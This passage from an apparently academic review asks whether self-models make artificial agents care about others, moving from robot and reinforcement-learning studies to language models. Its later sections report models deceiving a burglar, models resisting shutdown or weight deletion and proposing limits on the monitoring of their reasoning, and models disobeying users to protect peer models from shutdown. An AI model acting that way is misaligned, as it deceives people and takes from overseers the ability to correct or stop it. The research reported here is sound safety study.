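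### Coordination without concern

The agents in the painting task and in Liu and colleagues' games received a shared team reward, so even an agent that gave no weight to its partner's payoff (*w* = 0 in the earlier payoff example) benefited from cooperating. These experiments can show that a self-model improves coordination, but not that it makes an agent care about its partner.

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents that represent their own beliefs and goals separately from those of others. These agents inferred others' beliefs from their behaviour, and they collided less and duplicated less work than agents without this ability. This built-in self–other distinction helped them work efficiently, but they did not use it to respond to anyone's distress.

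Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition. This complicates the tool view, which holds that a self-model helps the agent that has it both compete and cooperate. An agent that models itself may understand its rivals better but also be easier for them to understand. In the attention experiment, the agent's being easier to understand was the larger effect. If the same happened in a competitive game, the self-model could make an agent easier to exploit.

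### Using oneself to model a partner or a rival

An earlier experiment, described in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), did include competition. Its agents infer the other player's hidden goal by working out which goal would have led them to act as that player did. Each agent has a network that chooses its actions based on its goal and the state of the game. The agent runs this same network from the other player's position and adjusts its guess about the goal until the predicted action matches what the player did.

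The agents have no separate description of themselves, so this is a self-model only in a loose sense. But it is close to Gallup's and Humphrey's idea of understanding others by analogy with oneself. The researchers compared these agents with others that ignored the other player's goal and with others that learned to predict the other player's actions without inferring a goal.

In a cooperative game, two agents collected coins of three colours. Both earned points for coins in either agent's colour and lost points for coins in the third, but each knew only its own colour. Agents that used themselves as a model of their partner learned to favour the partner's colour over the third one. The other agents could not tell which of those two colours was their partner's, even though some correctly predicted their partner's next action about half the time.

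In a competitive game, two agents needed some of the same scarce items to complete different recipes, and only one could succeed. Agents that used themselves as a model won about 75 to 80% of games against the other types, which won about 15 to 20%. Depending on the rewards, the same method helped agents serve a shared goal in one game and deprive a rival in the other.

The method had a smaller advantage in another cooperative game, in which one agent had to hold a door open by standing on a switch while the other went through to its goal. An agent could infer its partner's goal only after learning to play both roles itself, much as Gallup's helper knows what it is like to carry a large box. Raileanu and colleagues also assumed that the other player was like the agent itself, which Humphrey's short cut requires too.

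*Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) still lists this method among ways of inferring another agent's intentions. But agents may not need a purpose-built component to model others. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that agents with a memory can develop such models when they are useful.

### A helpful robot with one line changed

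Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed even more directly that the same predictions can serve opposite aims. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The "human" walked towards one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and could take no action, go to either button or point to either button. About once a second, it predicted where both robots would end up after each of these five options, and how good each outcome would be for itself and for the "human".

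A single line of code determined which outcome the robot preferred. The researchers changed only that line:

| Robot | What it maximised | Human heading for the wrong button | Human heading for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's outcome | Pointed to the correct button | Did not interfere |
| Competitive | Its own outcome | Went to the correct button itself | Went to the correct button itself |
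| Aggressive | The opposite of the human's outcome | Did nothing | Pointed to the wrong button |

All three robots had the same model of their own movements and the human's. The aggressive robot, like the ethical one, depended on the human trusting its advice. A model of oneself and others therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent prosocial, at least when the model is as simple as the one these robots had.

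Vanderelst and Winfield programmed the robots' knowledge and aims separately, so the robots can't show whether the two are as separate in animals. De Waal's account links them through shared feeling, which these robots lacked. To test his idea in a machine, researchers would need an agent whose own state changed with another's condition. They would then have to add or remove its ability to tell whether the distress was its own or the other's.

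## Artificial agents whose interests are tied to another's

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built agents whose own state could change with a partner's. Each agent had to keep its energy close to a target. The design separates knowing that another is in need from being affected by that need, two things that usually go together in animals.

### Knowing about hunger and sharing it

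An agent's drive, *D*, measures how far its energy is from the target. Its reward at each step is the fall in its drive, multiplied by a constant *β*:

*r*<sub>t+1</sub> = *β*(*D*<sub>t</sub> − *D*<sub>t+1</sub>)

Eating when hungry therefore earns a reward, and becoming hungry costs one. When the researchers couple two agents, the partner's drive counts towards the agent's own, with *w* set to 0.5:

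*D* = *D*<sub>self</sub> + *wD*<sub>partner</sub>

The simplest of the three environments imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, always has food and chooses at each step whether to eat or to pass food to its partner, which cannot feed itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, so a hungry possessor earns a reward of about 2.9 by eating, before the reward is multiplied by *β*. Feeding a hungry partner earns the possessor about 1.5 if the two are coupled and nothing otherwise. A coupled possessor should therefore eat when it is hungry and pass food when only its partner is.

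Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy? | Partner's drive counts? | What the possessor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, without regard to need |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more often when the partner was hungry |

In the second environment, the partner was trapped at one end of a row of five positions and the food was at the other end, so the possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across. In the third, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Helping again arose only when the agents were coupled.

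The cognitive agents' failure is not surprising, because without coupling they were like the agent with *w* = 0 in the earlier example of helping and stealing, which never helped. The partner's death ended the episode, but this gave a selfish agent little reason to help. The rewards over an episode add up to roughly the total fall in drive from start to finish, so a longer life added little reward in itself.

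The difference between the affective and full conditions is more informative. An affective agent lost reward when its partner went hungry but could not observe whose need caused the loss, and it fed the partner indiscriminately. Agents in the full condition could also observe the partner's energy, and they helped according to its need. This agrees with de Waal's idea that shared feeling motivates help and a self–other distinction directs it. But de Waal also expects an animal without that distinction to attend only to its own distress, and the affective agents helped anyway. They could not escape the partner's distress and could relieve it only by feeding the partner.

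### Reading a partner through oneself

Animals can't observe each other's energy directly, so Yoshida and Man gave their agents an outward display to stand in for emotional expression. Identical fixed networks turned each agent's energy into five visible numbers. The possessor had access to both its own energy and its own display, so it could train a second network, the decoder, to infer energy from the display. Training reduced the mean squared difference between inferred and actual energy. The possessor then applied the decoder to its partner's display and used the result to estimate the partner's drive.

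The decoder is a self-model that uses Humphrey's short cut of reading others through oneself. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average in the second environment, with 95% confidence intervals. The cognitive and full agents here observed the decoded energy rather than the raw display.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
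| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its target energy and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents did not help their partners. Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition, but its benefit in the affective condition is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Even an untrained decoder lengthened survival among coupled agents, which the researchers did not expect and could not fully explain. The self-model made coupled agents better at helping but gave uncoupled agents no reason to help. Like Humphrey's short cut, it relied on the two agents being alike, in this case in how they expressed hunger.

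### Cutting the connection

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a simpler agent whose every step can be inspected. The agent has a hand-written controller and does not learn. The controller is recurrent, meaning that its earlier states feed into its later ones. The agent plans ahead and scores each plan by the internal state it predicts for itself. Its distress is its own energy shortfall plus *λ* times its partner's shortfall, so *λ* has the same role as *w*.

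In the one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55, its partner starts with 0.20, and there is one item of food. The agent switches from eating to passing when *λ* rises above about 0.91. At *λ* = 0.95, it passes the food and ends with 0.54 instead of 0.79, while its partner ends with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

The rescue task takes place in a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in the middle. Uncoupled agents fetched the food and ate it, whether or not they had access to the partner's state. Coupled agents carried the food across and delivered it to the partner at the ninth step.

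Sanyal then lesioned the coupling in two ways, by switching it off and by feeding the agent an incorrect signal of its partner's energy. Both lesions abolished helping in both tasks, while a sham lesion that left the coupling intact did not. With the second lesion, the agent still received an extra signal, so its helping must have depended on the partner's actual condition.

Sanyal acknowledges that setting *λ* to 0 removes the only way the partner's state could affect the agent's choice. The experiment therefore can't show that observation never leads to helping in more complex agents. The planner also scores plans partly on the coupled distress, so the partner's hunger lowers a plan's score much as a term for the partner's welfare would. This weakens Sanyal's claim that coupling is not just a reward for helping under another name, which rests on the planner having no separate term for the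 partner's welfare.

Coupling did not guarantee a rescue either. When living and moving used little energy, a *λ* of 0.25 was enough for the agent to save its partner. When they used a medium or high amount, the agent did not save its partner in time at any *λ* up to 1.

### Concern for a partner that defects

In both sets of experiments, the partner was mostly passive or had the same aims. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could take advantage of each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions by how well the predicted outcomes match their preferences and how much they expect to learn. In the game, each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned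 none.

An agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of *λ* and its own a weight of 1 − *λ*. If it expects the partner to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is better than defecting by

5*λ* − *p* − 1

It therefore prefers to cooperate when *λ* is above (1 + *p*)/5. Above 0.4, this holds whatever it expects the partner to do.

Over 100 rounds, pairs of selfish agents (*λ* = 0) never both cooperated, even when they learned to predict each other. Pairs with *λ* = 0.6 had the same ability to predict each other, and both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner is separate from being concerned for it. However, the selfish agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round defecting earns a selfish agent more whatever its partner does, so no prediction could have changed their choice.

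Prediction did matter for agents with some concern for each other. When both had *λ* = 0.3, learning about each other raised mutual cooperation from 1.5% to 19.5% of rounds, but at *λ* = 0.5 it made no difference. Against a partner that copied its previous move, an agent with *λ* = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two. Both results fit the tool view, since better information changed what an agent did without changing how much it cared.

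Agents did badly when their concern was one-sided. An agent with *λ* = 0.6 scored about 5 points a round less than its selfish partner, close to the worst possible result. It could learn that its partner always defected, but its *λ* was fixed and above 0.4, so it kept cooperating. Animals may avoid this by caring selectively, as prairie voles do when they console familiar companions but not strangers.

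### Self–other overlap in language models

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce deception in language models by making them process information about others more like information about themselves. They took the idea from neuroscience. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than most people between their brain responses to their own and others' distress, and people with psychopathic traits show less.

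The researchers wrote prompts in pairs. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob intends to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Each prompt produces a set of activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Fine-tuning, or further training of the existing model, reduced the average squared difference between the two sets at one layer:

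*L* = mean[(*A*<sub>self</sub> − *A*<sub>other</sub>)²]

The loss contains no information about which answer is honest. In the test, the model and a burglar named Bob both want an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks the model where it is. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model recommended the room with a cheap object.

| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive when told to be honest | Deceptive after overlap training |
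|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect also appeared in versions of the story with a different name, goal or wording. In a less similar story about a treasure hunt, deception fell to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. General ability hardly changed in Mistral and fell slightly in the other two.

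The size of the effect in Mistral is uncertain. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate probably depends on details of the test. Both sets of figures come from the same team, and a replication by another laboratory would be more convincing. It is also unclear whether overlap caused the improvement in Gemma. The researchers first measured overlap across the whole model and found no change. They found an increase only when they measured a different set of layers.

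Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on correctly locating a model's representations of itself and others. They propose that an agent should instead look for parts of its surroundings that it can predict using its own way of acting. In a small test, their system learned to imitate another agent's behaviour despite a decoy that moved at random. The researchers have given the system a way to recognise other agents, but not yet a reason to help them.

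A model can also be honest without being concerned for Bob. If it has learned to name the room with the valuable object, whoever asks, it would pass the burglar test without giving any weight to Bob's interests. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in research on misbehaving models, recommends checking that a treatment changes the target behaviour more than closely related behaviours. Researchers could check whether overlap training also makes a model more willing to give something up for Bob when he has not asked it a question.

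Carauleanu and colleagues' second experiment shows how an agent might become honest by becoming indifferent to others. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal and earned a reward for luring a red agent to the fake one. After overlap training, the blue agent moved more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, although the reward for deception remained. The paired inputs differed only in whether the red agent was nearby, so a blue agent that completely ignored the red one would have perfect overlap and would never try to lure it to the fake landmark.

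### Blurring the line between self and other

De Waal thinks concern for others requires distinguishing self from other, and overlap training seems to blur that distinction. Too much overlap could also misdirect help. For example, a robot that treated a person's wish for coffee as its own might fetch coffee for itself instead of the person.

Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this with a story in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time when asked where Bob thought the object was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. The training therefore left the distinction between the model's beliefs and Bob's mostly intact. But De Waal's argument is about feelings and needs, which this test did not cover.

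Merging agents' internal states more directly can make one agent mistake another's priorities for its own. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, gave two copies of the same language model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability. One copy then gained access to the other's cache, the stored results of processing its text. In every answer, it reported a fact that only its partner had been told. But when asked which priority it had originally received, it named its partner's about 49% of the time in both models tested. It never did this without access to the cache, or when the partner sent a signed text message instead.

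Placing the cache before the receiver's own text reduced the error to 5% in one model but only to 43% in the other, and the receiver still did not get better at identifying its partner's priority. Xu's result shows that a model can use another's information without keeping track of whose it is, but overlap training is a milder intervention than a shared cache and may not cause the same confusion.

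Yoshida and Man's full condition avoids this problem because the agent receives its own energy level and its partner's as separate inputs and combines them only in its drive. This is closer to what de Waal describes.

### Whether coupling could arise unprompted

A designer supplied the coupling in all the simulated agents that helped. Yoshida and Man chose *w*, and Sanyal and Albarracin and colleagues chose *λ*. The experiments show that coupling can be enough to produce helping under the right conditions, but they don't show that an agent would develop coupling without a designer. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports that networks playing a cooperative game developed shared representations of self and other, but coupling between self and other was one of the conditions that encouraged these representations.

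*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that an agent's interests could also become tied to another's by accident. Suppose an agent learns to predict its own rewards from a compressed description of each situation. If "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" have similar descriptions, the agent may predict a low reward for both, even though only its own injuries have ever lowered its reward. A selfish agent could then start to avoid harm to others.

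This argument reverses the usual prediction about self-models. With more experience, the agent could learn that another's injury does it no harm, and a clearer distinction between self and other would help it learn this. If coupling arises this way, a better self-model could make an agent less concerned about others, unless something else keeps their distress important to it.

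## How a language model's picture of itself affects its treatment of others

Designers set the simulated agents' self-model and concern for others separately, but a language model acquires both from text. It first learns to predict large amounts of human writing, and further training shapes how it answers users and describes itself. Researchers can change how a model describes itself and check whether its treatment of others also changes. But a language model can describe almost any character convincingly, so its descriptions of itself may be weak evidence of what it knows or how it will act.

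### What could count as a self-model

A language model might recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, or describe its own nature. Any of these could count as a self-model if the model also uses the information to guide what it does.

Recognising its own text is the nearest a language model comes to the mirror test, and the evidence that models can do it is mixed. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a passage, and the answers were close to random guesses. When asked only whether they had written the passage themselves, most models scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no.

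St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that how well a model recognises its own text depends on how researchers ask. Models generally did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. They also tended to claim whichever text they rated more highly, so a model seemed to recognise its own writing when the other author was weaker but did worse than chance when the other author was stronger. Text quality doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the researchers estimated that 21 of 23 model set-ups would still pick out their own text more than half the time against an equally capable model. For 17 of these, the estimate was clearly above chance.

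Some evidence also suggests that models can predict their own behaviour. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes experiments in which Jan Betley and others trained models to make risky economic choices or write insecure code. The models then described these habits accurately, although no training example had described them. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* summarises related work in which Jack Lindsey, at the AI company Anthropic, inserted a concept into a model's internal activity. The model reported an "injected thought" before it had written anything about the concept.

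A model's descriptions of its own nature are the weakest evidence, because they vary with training. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, note that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 denies being conscious, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 says it may be, in line with the document Anthropic uses to train it. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) reports that several small models deny being sentient, and that methods for detecting untruthful answers found no sign that these denials were false. But Ethan Perez and others earlier found models that strongly endorsed the statement "I am phenomenally conscious".

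A model's description of itself can also be role-play. If a user tells a model to act as a conscious machine, its answers will usually fit the part. But even a false or acted description could work as a self-model if it changes how the model behaves in other ways.

### Models trained to claim that they are conscious

Chua and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They then measured 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned. They did the same with two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. This training targeted only what the models claimed about themselves, whereas self–other overlap training changed how models processed information about others.

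GPT-4.1 changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and privacy. It expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to the deletion of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It also asked for more independence and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. Its views on having a physical body and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, did not clearly change. The two open models changed in the same directions, but less.

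The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also expressed empathy towards people more often. It kept helping with tasks that conflicted with its stated preferences, and the researchers did not see it sabotage any. It acted on its preferences only when invited to. For example, when a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring models' reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses limiting the monitoring.

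One change in self-description therefore increased both expressed concern for people and self-protection. Gallup would expect self-awareness to have both kinds of effect. But most of the tests measured the models' stated preferences, which don't always match their behaviour. From stated preferences alone, the researchers might have expected the model to refuse tasks that it completed. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) proposes combining verbal reports with tests of behaviour for this kind of question.

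The same caution applies to expressed empathy. A model's kind words can comfort a user, but they don't show that the model would give anything up to help them.

#### New preferences or old ones applied to itself?

The controls make it unlikely that unusual training alone caused the changes. Chua and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4.1 to claim that it was running on a toaster, and its behaviour did not differ significantly from the original model's. A copy trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI. In a follow-up, they trained on more natural answers that a model had generated, and the effect became stronger. They suspect this was because those answers discussed consciousness at greater length.

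Role-play is harder to rule out. When the researchers told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally changed in the same directions as they did after fine-tuning, and by more. The fine-tuned model may have learned to play the same part without being told to.

A commenter on the researchers' post suggested instead that GPT-4.1 may already have had views about how people should treat conscious machines, and started to apply them to itself once it claimed to be one. The commenter asked the original GPT-4.1 how good or bad various kinds of treatment would be for a "conscious AI", on what appears to be a scale from −5 to +5. It rated deleting the AI's weights −4, using it purely as a tool −5 and giving it more autonomy +4. The ratings correlated with the preferences in the study at 0.77, so they could account for about 59% of the variation in those preferences.

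The exact figure is uncertain because this was a quick test with one prompt and one answer. But the result suggests a simple explanation for the extra empathy too, because the original model also gave +4 to a conscious AI genuinely caring about humans. If that explanation is right, the fine-tuning changed the model's picture of itself and left its moral views mostly unchanged, which would fit the tool view.

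#### Models rewarded for expressing feelings

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, measured different effects of a similar change. They rewarded five small models for human-like answers to questions about feelings, such as whether the model feared death, with each model judging its own answers. For comparison, they rewarded other copies of the same models for the opposite kind of answer. They repeated each kind of training five times.

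The human-like models did not become reliably better at understanding emotions. On a test of emotional intelligence, two scored higher than their oppositely trained copies and three scored lower. On a test of social bias, all five did 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points worse when the text did not contain enough information to answer, but they did slightly better when it did. They were 0.5 to 1.9 points less truthful on a test of common misconceptions, but answered correctly slightly more often on a test that included prompts with a user's opinion.

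These differences are small, and some could come from the opposite training rather than the human-like training. The study also can't confirm that claiming consciousness leads to self-preservation, because the researchers rewarded expressions of self-preservation directly. But it suggests that a model can learn to talk about its own feelings without getting better at recognising other people's.

### Minds in animals, machines and oneself

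According to Gallup, an animal that knows its own mind can attribute minds to others. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, report something that looks similar in three small language models. They shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with claiming to be conscious, then had them rate from 0 to 10 the degree to which various things have mental qualities. They compared these ratings with those of 500 people in the United States.

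| What the model rated | Before the shift | After the shift | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | Not applicable |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Other natural things, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | Not reported |

The models attributed more mind to animals when they attributed more to themselves. But they also attributed almost as much mind to machines and the ocean as to humans, and more to animals than to humans. An agent that used knowledge of its own mind to judge which other things have minds should be more selective. The shift may instead have made the models more willing to agree with any statement about minds, including statements about themselves.

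Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that a model's view of itself causes its view of animals. They ran a control that replaced mental qualities with physical ones, such as durability, but it concerned how safety training had changed the model's internal representations, so it can't rule out that the ratings reflect a general tendency to agree.

The shift did not affect the models' theory of mind, which the researchers measured with questions about what characters in stories think. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar separation. Kim and colleagues add that suppressing claims of consciousness did make the models they examined at the start of the project worse at such questions, but that this changed with newer releases. The newer models can therefore reason about human minds whether or not they claim to have one.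 This fits Humphrey's outside observer, since a language model is trained on many descriptions of people.

The experiment included no decisions about animals, so it also doesn't show whether a model would treat an animal better if it attributed a mind to it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lucius Caviola and others in which models had to give life-saving medicine to either a sick human or a sick chimpanzee. The models' choices depended more on the patients' mental capacities than people's choices did, and the models favoured the chimpanzee when its capacities were greater. If attributing greater mental capacities to animals affects such choices, a model may help an animal instead of a person.

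### Playing a game against "yourself"

Long and Teplica measured behaviour instead of stated views, using a public goods game that economists use to study cooperation. Two models play 20 rounds. In each round, each model receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a model's gain for the round is

(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

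where *C* is its own contribution and *T* is the total. If both contribute everything, each gains 16. If neither contributes, each gains 10. But a contributed point returns only 0.8 to the model that gave it, so each model does better in a single round by giving nothing.

In the earlier payoff example, contributing one point lowers the giver's payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8. An agent should therefore contribute if *w*, the weight it gives to the other's payoff, is above 0.25. An agent that expects its opponent to make exactly the same choice has a different reason to contribute. Its opponent will match each point it gives, and the two points together will return 1.6 points to each player. Even a wholly selfish agent (*w* = 0) should then contribute everything. So giving more to a copy of itself is not necessarily a sign that a model is concerned for the copy.

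Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also instructed models to prioritise collective welfare or their own payoff, or gave them neither instruction. In a second study, they reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who their opponent was and stopped asking for reasons. The table shows how many more points per round models contributed when told they faced themselves.

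| Model | Both collective, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the effect depended on the instructions. Models instructed to favour the group gave less when told they were playing against themselves, while those instructed to be selfish gave more. According to one sentence in the paper, selfish pairs also gave less, but this contradicts the paper's figures and conclusion, so it is probably a mistake.

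The selfish models may have expected a copy to match their contributions. It is harder to explain why models that had to favour the group gave less. Long and Teplica are still uncertain, but suggest that these models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

The effect was much weaker in the second study, though the researchers describe it as slightly weaker. Among selfish pairs, the average size of the difference fell from about 2.7 points to 0.4, and the difference changed direction in two of the four models. The researchers changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasons together, so it isn't clear which of these mattered.

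In a third study, four copies of the same model actually played one another. When told this, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to about 2.5 points more per round, the opposite of the first study's result. With the selfish instruction, copies of Qwen3 also gave more, but copies of Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Telling a model that it is playing itself can change its behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may behave differently.

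### Favouring one's own text

Companies often use language models to judge other models' work, so it matters whether a judge favours its own answers. Researchers call this self-preference. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and others reported that the better a fine-tuned model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether recognizing their own text causes models to prefer it. They trained three models to identify their own text and then had them rank answers to 805 instructions. After the kind of training with the largest effects, one model ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher and another ranked its own 0.45 places higher. The third model, the smallest, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

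The researchers also trained two of the models to claim a different model's text as their own. One then ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher, and the other ranked them 0.33 places higher. The models seemed to favour text they had learned to call their own, even if they hadn't written it. But the training also rewarded them for picking that text out, and they may have carried the habit over to judging. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model to pick out another model's text without claiming it.

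Other evidence for the link is also ambiguous. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models acting as judges favour their own answers more when they identify those answers as theirs. But models tend to claim text that they consider good, so the preference might cause the identification rather than result from it.

Much of the apparent self-preference may come from uncertainty. A judge that is unsure which of two answers is better will make mistakes, and some of these will happen to favour its own answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four well-known studies and compared each judge's verdicts with its verdicts on similar pairs that did not include its own work. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After correcting for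 it, half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some evidence of bias remained.

Models may also prefer text written by any model, not just their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the general pattern, a difference that could easily be chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public and came from other researchers.

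This shared preference for AI-written text could harm people who write their own product descriptions or job applications, even if the model judging them cannot recognise its own writing. The model might choose AI-written text simply because the style is familiar, without identifying the author. The outcomes alone would not distinguish this from loyalty to other AI systems.

### Protecting other models

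Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another model. All eight sometimes disobeyed the user to protect the other model, though nobody had told them to protect it. They were more protective if records showed that the other model had cooperated with them, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Gemini 3 Pro acted to prevent its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. In some of the written reasoning, a model's own survival mattered for its partner's sake. Such reasoning may not reflect what caused the behaviour, and a model may also act differently if it identifies the scenario as a likely test.

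#### Care, imitation or loyalty

Protecting a cooperative partner resembles the selective care of prairie voles, but it also resembles how loyal friends behave in many human stories. A model that had learned to continue such stories would protect its allies more than its enemies without being concerned for either. According to Kahn, the explanations that the researchers consider include role-play, imitation of training data, a real motive to preserve other models, and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

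If models protect other AI systems out of loyalty to AI, they should protect an AI more readily than a person. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, which repeated the main experiments with five of the models, tested this by replacing the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. It confirmed that models protect their peers, but found no significant difference in how readily they protected the AI and the human. This counts against loyalty to AI as the main explanation, although a small difference could have gone undetected. The result also doesn't show whether the models cared about either one or were avoiding anything that looked like harm.

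*SurvAIval* (2026), which compared pairs of similar scenarios across 15 models, provides some evidence for the broader explanation. In one pair, either the agent itself or an ordinary tool faced a shutdown or similar loss, and the agents protected the tool at least as often as themselves. An ordinary tool has no feelings or interests, so concern for another mind can't easily explain why the agents protected it.

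In another pair, an agent's memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes in one version but not in the other. Agents acted to preserve themselves more often when people would have lost the notes. Some apparent self-preservation may therefore protect other people or the agent's task. But in two other comparisons, agents preserved themselves more when they would bear the loss themselves, so concern for others does not explain all of it.

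#### When care for one party harms another

Even if a model did care about its peer, protecting the peer could harm the people who wanted to shut it down. They might be replacing a faulty system or stopping a dangerous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown would do 10 units of harm to the peer and preventing it would do 20 units of harm to the users. A model that gives both a weight of 1 would let the shutdown go ahead. A model that gives the peer a weight of 1 and the users a weight of 0.4 would prevent it, because it counts the harm to the users as only 8. Both models care equally about the peer, but the second does more harm because it cares less about the users.

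A model's picture of itself could affect these weights by changing which others it treats as like itself. After fine-tuning, the version of GPT-4.1 that claimed to be conscious asserted that language models in general deserve moral consideration. It expressed more empathy towards people, but also proposed limits on the monitoring that people could use to catch an unsafe model.

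## Experiments that could separate the three views

The three views differ on what should happen when an agent's self-model improves and nothing else changes. Few studies can test this, because self-knowledge, intelligence and concern usually vary together. Researchers could design better tests for animals, and stricter ones for language models, because they can train many copies of a model that differ in only one respect.

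### Four tests with animals

| Test | Precondition view | Irrelevance view | Tool view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror test and consolation in the same chimpanzees | Only chimpanzees that recognise themselves console | Self-recognition doesn't predict consoling | Chimpanzees that recognise themselves are better at helping friends and at outwitting rivals |
| Scent test for prairie voles | Voles that console recognise their own scent | Voles can console without recognising their own scent | Voles that recognise their own scent are better at both care and rivalry |
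| Mirror training for monkeys | Trained monkeys console more | Training doesn't affect consoling | Training helps monkeys pursue the aims they already have |
| Comparison across the family tree | Consolation evolves only where self-recognition already exists | Consolation evolves with shared care of young | Self-recognition goes with consolation in tolerant species and with deception in competitive ones |

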